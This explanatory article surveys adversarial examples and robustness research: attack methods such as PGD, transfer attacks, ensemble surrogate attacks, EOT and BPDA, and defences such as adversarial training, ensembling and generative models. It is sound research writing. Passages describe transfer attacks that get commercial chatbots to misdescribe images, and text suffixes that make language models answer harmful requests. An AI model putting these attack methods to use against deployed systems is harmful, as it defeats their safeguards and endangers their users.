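# Sources of adversarial robustness: generative training versus ensembling

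## What are adversarial examples, and what would make a model robust to them?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph that a neural network labels correctly. An attacker shifts its pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network then gives it an unrelated label, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found such changes for every network they studied, and one of their figures shows a column of unrelated photographs that a network labelled "ostrich" after they were altered.

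Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the model still labeled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

The standard defence is adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the right answers on the attacked inputs. This makes the network only partly robust and takes a lot of compute. Researchers have therefore hoped to get robustness in other ways, and two ideas have lasted. One is generative training, where a model learns to represent the data itself as well as the labels. The other is ensembling, which combines predictions from several models or from several views of one input.

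### Budgets, norms and robust accuracy

To specify how slight a change must be, researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε, and a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the L∞ norm. Colour values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change every one of them by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

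Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, write the attacker's goal as two conditions on a change δ to an image x whose correct class is y:

$$\arg\max_{c}\; p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq y \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

In words, the network's most probable class must be wrong, and the change must stay within the budget. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no such δ exists. There are far too many permitted changes to try them all, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a better attack can only lower. One standard network that Salvatore and colleagues examined classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%.

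What the attacker knows also matters. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one made with little or no knowledge, where the attacker may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. Most real attackers are closer to the black-box case. Researchers still test white-box attacks because a defence that survives an attacker with access to its weights and gradients should also survive a less informed one. Some black-box attackers use a transfer attack, which means attacking a model of their own and then using the resulting adversarial examples on the target.

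### How an attack finds the change

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Most later attacks turn this round. They fix the budget and look for the most damaging change inside it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss, a measure of its error. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, uses the same calculus to compute how the loss changes with each pixel value, and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

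The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established as the reference attack.

1. Start from a random point inside the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a small fixed step α, up if the gradient there is positive and down if it is negative.
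4. Wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2.

As a formula, with Π for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

The L∞ budget limits each pixel value separately, so the attack moves every one by a full step and uses only the sign of the gradient to choose the direction. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 within a budget of 8 (on the 0 to 255 scale), with 7 steps during training and 20 in their hardest test.

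"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. The runs ended in many different places with nearly the same loss, so the paper conjectures that no attack relying only on gradients would find examples with much higher loss. This assumes that the gradients are informative. Some defences have gradients that mislead the attacker even though adversarial examples still exist, which is called gradient masking.

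### Why invisible changes add up

The simplest possible classifier shows how this can happen at all. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results; a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". An attacker who adds δ changes the score like this:

$$w^\top (x+\delta) = w^\top x + w^\top \delta$$

To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker pushes every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that with n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score then moves by εmn. For a CIFAR-sized image with an average weight of 0.05, that is

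$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.05 \times 3072 \approx 4.8$$

Each pixel value contributes less than 0.002 to the total change of 4.8 in the score, and no single change is visible. But if the score is a log-odds, as in logistic regression, the total is enough to change the prediction from 92% "dog" to 92% "cat". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have size 0.05, random changes typically move the score by about 0.09, which is about 55 times less. The total also grows with the number of inputs, even when the limit on the change to each input stays the same, so an attacker can move the score further on larger images.

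Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen in them. As evidence, they offered the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single full-sized step along the sign of the gradient. It raised one network's error rate to 89.4% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the pixel range.

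This linear account of deep networks is at best incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption and found significant non-linear behaviour even very close to an input, with more of it in the attack direction than in random directions. Salvatore and colleagues add that a linear account has trouble explaining why attacks with many steps beat attacks with one. The arithmetic shows that a model can have adversarial examples without anything unusual inside it, but it doesn't settle why deep networks have them, and researchers still don't agree on the reason. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) calls the question open and studies superposition as a newer candidate explanation. In superposition, a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, so the features overlap, and attacks exploit the overlap.

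### Adversarial training and what it costs

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from before. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding weights for which even the worst permitted change does little damage. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels. The attacks must be recomputed at each step because earlier ones were computed against weights that have since changed.

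Adversarial training does make networks more robust. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and later methods have passed 70%. But training takes roughly eight times as much computation, because seven attack steps add seven forward and backward passes to every update. The network must also be larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% for the robust network of the same design.

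Adversarial training can give narrow protection, and this is its most important drawback when comparing defences. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network against their one-step attack and cut its error rate on that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets, networks trained this way overfit to the one-step attack and had no robustness against PGD. Even PGD training doesn't guarantee robustness to changes outside the set used in training. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network was robust up to its training budget, but its accuracy fell sharply soon after it.

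### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the "squiggles"

People in AI safety came to disagree about whether scaling up adversarial training would eventually make models robust. The 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts a 2018 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about controlling advanced AI, and Paul Christiano, who had proposed ways of training such systems to be safe. Yudkowsky expected any function learned by gradient descent to have the kind of "weird squiggles" that adversarial examples expose, where an input looks typical but gets the wrong label. He wrote, "You cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power". Christiano guessed that classifying all small variations of an image correctly simply takes a bigger model and more data than classifying most of them, and that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably work. He asked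 whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Adversarial examples matter beyond photographs, and they can arise without anyone intending an attack. Suppose a developer trains a model to judge whether a proposed action is good, then uses it to steer a powerful search over possible actions. The search will find whatever scores highest, and that may be an input on which the model is badly wrong, even if the model is right on nearly everything that occurs naturally.

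Mądry and colleagues' finding that larger networks withstand attacks better gives some support to Christiano's guess. The essay also cites an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo in which images built to change the answers of adversarially trained networks also changed the answers of people who saw them briefly. This is roughly what one would expect if the networks had come to see more as people do. The essay's tentative view is that the squiggles can be removed. One reader objected that adversarial training only patches symptoms. Adversarial training also needs a list of the changes an attacker may make, and nobody knows how to write that list for a very capable optimiser. The objection seems right, if limited, and is a good reason to want robustness that doesn't depend on training against particular attacks.

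### Generative models and diffusion

An ordinary classifier is discriminative. It estimates p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the image x, and nothing else. A generative model estimates how probable the data are, and a generative classifier does so class by class. It estimates p(x|y), which says how likely this exact image would be if the class were "cat", and again if it were "dog". Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

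$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}$$

If all classes are equally common, this means choosing the class under which the image is most likely. Estimating p(x|y) is much harder than estimating p(y|x) directly, because the model has to account for every pixel, not just the details that separate cats from dogs.

Diffusion models are the leading way of doing this for images. Training starts by mixing a clean image x with random noise z:

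$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; z$$

The number ᾱ sets the mixture of image and noise. It is near 1 at the lowest noise level t, where the image is almost unchanged, and near 0 at the highest, where almost nothing but noise remains. The network receives the noisy image, the noise level and often a class label, and predicts the noise z. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true noise. Once it can predict the noise at every level, it can make new images by starting from pure noise and removing a little of the predicted noise at a time.

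A denoiser's average error on an image over all noise levels, suitably weighted, gives a lower bound on the image's log-probability, and smaller errors mean a higher bound. So if a diffusion model removes noise from a picture more accurately with the label "cat" than with the label "dog", the bound is higher for "cat", which suggests but doesn't prove that the picture is more probable under that label. Defenders can use such a model to score classes in this way, to clean up an input before another model classifies it, or to produce extra training images.

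### Two diagnoses and two remedies

The case for generative training begins with the fact that most predictive models, as NIST notes, learn only a decision boundary. The boundary assigns a class to every possible image, including the vast number that resemble nothing, and training barely constrains which classes those get. Salvatore and colleagues adjusted random noise until a standard network assigned some class more than 90% confidence. The results still looked like noise to a person, and they varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while by the same measure real photographs of a class vary in about 10. If a network's "cat" region fills nearly all of image space, every dog image is close to it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions, varying in as few as about 250 directions.

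This fits the diagnosis well, but it is weaker support for the remedy. Those 18 networks were all ordinary classifiers, so the correlation doesn't establish that modelling the data would shrink the regions. The argument also has a gap, because Bayes' rule only compares the classes with one another. A generative model can rate an attacked image as improbable under every class, which is useful for detecting the attack, but the label still flips if the attacker makes "dog" slightly less improbable than "cat".

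A competing explanation is that each model has its own errors, caused by its random starting weights and the order of its training data, and that attacks exploit these errors. On this view, the remedy is an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models into one prediction, usually by averaging their probabilities or taking a vote. A self-ensemble does this within a single model, combining predictions from several layers, resolutions or noisy copies of the input. If an attack makes each of five models fail on 20% of images, and the failures are independent, a majority vote fails on only about 6%. This benefit depends on the failures being independent, and an attacker who knows about all five models will look for one change that fools them all.

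Goodfellow and colleagues tested both generative training and ensembling in 2014, on MNIST with the one-step attack and a perturbation budget of 0.25. Their generative model was a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, which classifies digits well by itself (0.88% error), so the attack had to go through the generative model rather than a separate classifier on top. Its error under attack was 97.5%. They concluded that being generative is not enough to make a model robust, but allowed that another form of generative training might help. That reservation was fair, since they had tested only one generative model, and it was not a diffusion model.

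The ensemble had twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds. Against an attack on all twelve at once, its error was 91.1%, no better than the 89.4% of a single network. Images made by attacking only one of the twelve still produced an error of 87.9% when given to the whole ensemble.

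## Why does an attack on one model often fool another?

Researchers say an adversarial example transfers when it is made for one model, the surrogate, and also fools another, the target. This happened to the twelve-network ensemble of Goodfellow and colleagues.

Transfer limits how much an ensemble can gain. The five-model vote's failure rate of only 6% depended on the models failing independently. If each model still fails on 20% of images, but all five fail together on 10% and their remaining failures are independent, the vote fails on about 11%. Adding more such models cannot bring that below 10%.

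### The first measurements

Szegedy and colleagues were the first to report that adversarial examples transfer between models. They split the MNIST training digits into two halves, trained a network on each, and altered images just enough to fool the first network. At most 8.2% of these images fooled the second network, compared with an error rate of about 2% on unaltered images. When they increased the size of the changes from about 0.06 of the pixel range to 0.1, 43% of the first network's adversarial examples fooled the second. Random noise of that size caused less than 3% error.

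They also tested a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. Examples made for their two multi-layer networks fooled it at most 2.7% of the time, but examples made for the classifier itself fooled it every time.

Transfer also occurs between quite different kinds of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) attacked a logistic regression on MNIST and gave the resulting images to other classifiers. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of them and a decision tree 87.42%. The paper also tested an ensemble of five classifiers that voted on each image: a neural network, a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. Few ensembles are more varied, but up to 44.14% of transferred examples fooled this one. The neural network alone misclassified at most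 38.27%, so the ensemble's worst result was worse than that of its best member.

The same team attacked image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing how the classifiers worked. They sent each service 800 queries, trained a logistic regression to imitate its answers, and altered images to fool the imitation. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the altered images, and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

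### Similar gradients

If networks are nearly linear, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, and learn similar weights for the same task, then the small input changes that most increase their error are also similar. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic regressions that learned very similar weights from different sets of handwritten 3s and 7s.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, gave a more general account, which needs the loss to be roughly linear only near the input. Write g_s and g_t for the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss with respect to the image. Under an L2 budget, the attacker moves a distance ε along g_s, and the target's loss rises by about

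$$\epsilon\,\frac{g_s^\top g_t}{\|g_s\|_2} = \epsilon\,\|g_t\|_2\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack on the target would raise its loss by ε‖g_t‖, so cos θ is the fraction of the damage that carries over. Two random directions in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.018. A cosine of 0.2 looks like weak agreement, but it carries over a fifth of the damage, about eleven times as much as chance.

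The formula also shows why a target with small gradients is harder to attack, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Demontis and colleagues identified a third influence, the surrogate's loss surface. If that surface is very irregular, the attack tends to stop at a peak that other models don't have. In their experiments on digits, faces and Android malware, simpler surrogates usually worked better for this reason.

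*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) found, across tens of pairs of models, that the surrogate's and the target's gradients may diverge more and more after the first few steps of an attack. Taking more steps against the surrogate therefore doesn't reliably make the attack transfer better.

### Neighbouring boundaries

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) searched, for each MNIST digit, for perpendicular directions in which perturbing the image fooled a surrogate network. They found about 44 on average, of which about 25 also fooled a second network. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the second network 89% of the time, so the two networks shared a region of errors, not just isolated points. The overlap was much smaller for a pair of convolutional networks, where about 15 directions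 fooled the surrogate and only two transferred.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between two networks' decision boundaries. An image had to move an L2 distance of 1.64 along the attack direction to cross the surrogate's boundary, and the target's boundary was on average only 0.32 from the surrogate's. This explains the early MNIST result, because the smallest successful change stops at the surrogate's boundary and a slightly larger one crosses both. When the target was adversarially trained, the gap grew only to 0.63. They concluded that such training had mostly damaged the gradients and left the boundary roughly in place, which is one reason to test defences with transferred examples.

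Attacks don't always transfer, though. The same researchers built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, even though neither model was robust.

### Learning from wrong labels

Similar gradients and neighbouring boundaries explain how an attack carries over, but not why separately trained models come to resemble each other. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the resemblance to the data. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change:

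$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. It might be a faint texture that is more common in pictures of cats, including those outside the training set, but that people don't notice and an attacker can easily reverse. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it doesn't push a network to rely on ears rather than the texture.

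Their main experiment tested whether such features exist.

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Take each training image, say a dog, choose a class at random, say "cat", and alter the image slightly until the network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat". To a person it is still a dog with the wrong label.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

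The new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. None of its training pictures had a sensible label, so it must have learned to recognise cats from the adversarial changes.

The experiment has a loophole, because the attack can add a little of a cat's visible, robust features to the image, as Gabriel Goh showed in a reply to the paper. A second version closes it by giving all images of a class the same wrong label, so that every dog is labeled "cat". A network that relied on the visible features would then call real dogs cats and score below chance, but the new network still scored 43.7%.

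To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the second dataset. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. Preetum Nakkiran, another respondent, constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer, and new networks trained on them learned nothing useful. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) therefore accepts that some adversarial examples are bugs peculiar to one model, and maintains only that fixing those bugs would not remove the rest.

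This is the best explanation of transfer so far, and it's discouraging for ensembles. Averaging can cancel the mistakes peculiar to each member, but if all the members have learned the same fragile texture, an attacker who changes it will fool them all. Generative training doesn't obviously avoid the problem either, because if the texture really is more common in pictures of cats, a good model of those pictures should represent it.

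The features can be removed from training data. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept only the features an adversarially trained network used, and a network trained on it in the ordinary way was considerably robust.

### Attacking many surrogates at once

Attackers can use ensembles too. An attacker who doesn't know the target can look for one change that works on T surrogates, by minimising their average loss for a chosen wrong label y′:

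$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} L\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,y'\big)$$

A change that exploits a weakness in only one surrogate barely lowers the average across the surrogates, so the search tends to find weaknesses they share. An unseen model is likely to have those weaknesses too.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much this helps, using between 1 and 64 ordinary image classifiers as surrogates, a budget of 8/255 and seven unseen targets. The success rate followed

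$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

so each doubling of the number of surrogates added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 32 surrogates to 64 bought as much as going from one to two.

Liu and colleagues got these gains with an optimiser that favours directions on which the surrogates agree. Simple averaging was not enough, because the gradients of many surrogates pointed in different directions, so their average shrank towards zero and the attack stalled. This conflict is worst between surrogates of different designs. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, attacked a mixture of convolutional networks and vision transformers, which tend to rely on different parts of a picture. Simple averaging fooled unseen transformers 20.3% of the time and unseen convolutional networks 27.6%. Their method combines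 gradients from the regions each surrogate relies on with gradients from the regions it ignores, and it raised these rates to 46.7% and 51.0%.

Adding surrogates also helped attacks on defended targets. Liu and colleagues report gains of more than 20% against adversarially trained classifiers and more than 30% against DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model before classifying them. The first gain is less impressive than it sounds because one of the two adversarially trained targets was trained on the one-step attack, and such training gives only narrow protection.

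The attack on commercial chatbots that accept images used twelve versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, as surrogates. It counted as a success when the chatbot's description mentioned the object the attacker had chosen. Two models from 2024 were tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averaged over five objects, the attack succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-4o and 38% against Claude with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and 86% and 73% with a limit of 16/255. The perturbations looked more like the chosen object as the number of surrogates grew, so at 16/255 the attacker may partly be drawing a faint picture of the object.

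### Where transfer is weak

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that large perturbation budgets exaggerate transfer, because a strong enough distortion damages any model's accuracy. They used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and tested seven attacks on three ordinary networks of other designs. The best attack succeeded 71.9% of the time at a budget of 16/255 but only 14.3% of the time at 4/255, where plain PGD succeeded 2.8% of the time.

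Targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label, did worse still. The best succeeded 11.7% of the time at 16/255, and at 4/255 almost none worked. This fits a 2017 finding by Yanpei Liu and colleagues, described in the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), that examples meant to cause any error transfer easily, but those aimed at a particular label rarely produce that label on another model. Using many surrogates can overcome much of this, as the 2024 experiments showed, because a single network is a poor guide to the weaknesses that networks share.

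Transfer is also weak between ordinary and robust models. Wang and colleagues tested two ResNet-50s, one trained normally and one adversarially, and found success rates of at most 2.2% from the ordinary network to the robust one and 6.4% in the other direction. Among four adversarially trained networks of different designs, PGD attacks transferred 5.8% of the time on average. Direct attacks on these networks succeeded only about 30% of the time, so transferred attacks were roughly a fifth as successful as direct ones. For ordinary networks, which direct attacks almost always defeat, the ratio was about 3%. Robust models may therefore have fewer weaknesses but share a larger fraction of them. For this reason, some defenders try to train ensemble members to differ.

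### Counting attacks against a population

Transfer rates describe pairs of models, or one attack against many. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, an October 2026 study, instead counted how many different attacks it takes to break a whole population. For a pool of M models and a share q of them, their measure is

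$$\text{SAR}_q = \frac{1}{M}\,\min\{k : k \text{ attacks together break at least } qM \text{ models}\}$$

The value is 0.05 if one attack breaks all 20 models and 1 if each model needs its own attack. Finding the true minimum number of attacks is intractable, so the study estimated it with a greedy search that attacks all the models at once, sets aside those that break, and repeats on the rest. This estimate can be too high but not too low.

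Researchers first compared pools of 20 MNIST classifiers. Pools that varied in design, training data and training method took more attacks to break than pools that varied only in their random seeds. The researchers then fine-tuned the most varied pool on labels from a single teacher network, a form of distillation. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of the pool fell substantially, although each model was about as hard to break individually as before.

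The same seems to happen with language models. Here an attack is a short string of text added to a harmful request, and a model breaks if it gives a harmful answer. One pool had six models, five from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the other had eight from five developers. The researchers compared the original models with versions fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and then also on those of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The table gives the average number of attacks needed over 100 harmful requests.

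| Pool | Share to break | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After R1 and Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | all | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models | half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Eight models | all | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models | half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

Part of the fall may have occurred because fine-tuning made each model easier to break, so that any given attack broke more of them even if the models had not become more alike. In a third pool, of ten small language models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% while the systemic measure at 85% fell by 15.0%, so weaker individual models and greater similarity could both have contributed. The MNIST result is clearer evidence that a common teacher gives its students shared weaknesses.

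To fool a majority vote, an attacker needs one input that fools more than half the members, so the rows for half the pool are the closest to attacking an ensemble. Even before any distillation, about two attacks on average fooled half of the eight models, and little more than one fooled half of the six.

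## How is a defence tested, and what can a transfer attack show?

Anyone can verify a successful attack by giving the altered image to the model and checking the label. An attack can fail either because the model is robust near that image or because adversarial examples exist and the attack was too weak to find them. The measured robust accuracy is high in both cases. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one working attack refutes a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can work.

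Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, picked thirteen defences that had passed peer review at leading machine-learning conferences, and reduced the accuracy of every one well below the reported figure. Most of the developers had tried adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence under test. Surviving standard attacks is even weaker evidence of robustness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explain that researchers tuned those attacks against older defences, so they may well do badly against a new one for reasons unrelated to robustness.

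### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is the most common reason PGD misses adversarial examples that exist. PGD follows the gradient, so it fails to find them when the gradient is zero, random or misleading.

This can happen by accident. A classifier computes a score z for each class and converts the scores to probabilities p. The gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

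Suppose a wrong class scores 10 points below the correct one, which gives it a probability of about 0.00005. Multiplying all the scores by 20 keeps the classes in the same order for every image, so the model makes the same predictions and has the same adversarial examples. But the wrong class is now 200 points behind, and its probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. If the other wrong classes are as far behind, the computed gradient of the loss is zero, and PGD has no direction in which to change the image.

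In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem. Its accuracy was 79.67% against a version of PGD with the usual loss, but 40.22% against a mixture of attacks. The defence's developers had avoided the problem in their own evaluation, where they reported 43.17%.

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes of masking. Some defences contain an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Some are random, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. Others run a very long computation, such as passing an image repeatedly through a model that cleans it, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on the way back. Seven of nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference relied on masking, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and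 one partially. The other two were adversarial training and a close relative of it.

They also list five signs of masking:

- An attack with one step does better than an attack with many.
- An attack that doesn't use the model's gradients does better than one that does.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
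- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Developers sometimes overlook these signs in their own results. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), a defence called Sabre had higher accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack than under a single-step attack in its original evaluation. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to a trend of treating the list of signs as a sufficient test, because some defences that mask their gradients show none of the five signs.

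### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to test models without tuning by the user. It consists of four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly after all four.

1. The first is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them when progress slows, going back to the best point so far each time.
2. The second is the same search with a different loss.
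3. The third, called FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
4. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the model.

The loss in the second attack is built to resist the scaling problem. In its basic form it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_y}{z_{\text{1st}} - z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

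The numerator of the loss is the difference between the highest wrong-class score and the score of the correct class y, and the denominator is the difference between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 20 multiplies both by 20, so the loss stays the same.

Testing a defence with several kinds of attack makes a large difference to its measured accuracy. One defence kept 89.48% accuracy against the first attack and 0.00% against the second. Another, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image switch units on and off. FAB found no adversarial examples for it. Square Attack lowered its accuracy the most of the four attacks, to 20.44%, which is the second sign on the list.

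Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the model's original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than ten percentage points. In the worst case, the robust accuracy of an MNIST network fell from 64.25% to 0.00%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, and variants of adversarial training ranked highest.

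AutoAttack is meant as a minimum test, and the k-Winners-Take-All defence shows why. AutoAttack's four attacks together left one version of the defence with 18.50% accuracy. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and saw flat stretches with sudden jumps between them, so each gradient was valid only in a tiny region. At each step of their attack, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone.

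### Random defences and blocked gradients

For a random defence, the standard tool is expectation over transformation (EOT), which replaces the gradient from a single run with an average over m runs:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_j}(x),y\big)$$

Here r stands for the defence's random choices. One of the 2018 defences resized each image by a random amount and padded it with zeros at random. Its developers thought an attack on all possible choices would be computationally impossible, and their strongest attack reduced its accuracy to 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce it to 0.0%.

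Many random defences can be broken without EOT. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, broke the same resizing defence on every image with 200 steps of plain PGD, each using one gradient. The comparable EOT attack had used 30,000 gradients. The defence makes a new random choice at each PGD step, so a long run already averages over those choices. EOT helps when the defence is more strongly random.

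When a step in the defence blocks the gradient, attackers use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence first processes the image with a function g and then classifies it with f. The attacker runs the real g forwards, but puts a smooth stand-in in its place when computing the gradient. If g only cleans up the image, so that g(x) is close to x, the stand-in can be the identity, and the approximation is

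$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_u f(u)\,\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

For thermometer encoding, BPDA needs a different stand-in. The encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Changing 0.66 to 0.67 doesn't change the row, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues replaced the sudden steps with ramps on the backward pass. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, whereas the developers' own attack had left it at 50%. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from a claimed 80% to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training kept without the encoding. The combined defence did worse because the network had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that attack.

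### Choosing what to optimise

These tools don't help if the attack optimises the wrong objective. One of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores shift too much towards another class. It detected PGD examples because the model was abnormally confident about them. It also detected examples from attacks that look for the smallest change, because these lay so close to the decision boundary that noise pushed them back over it. The developers had attacked it with PGD combined with EOT, which rarely got past the defence.

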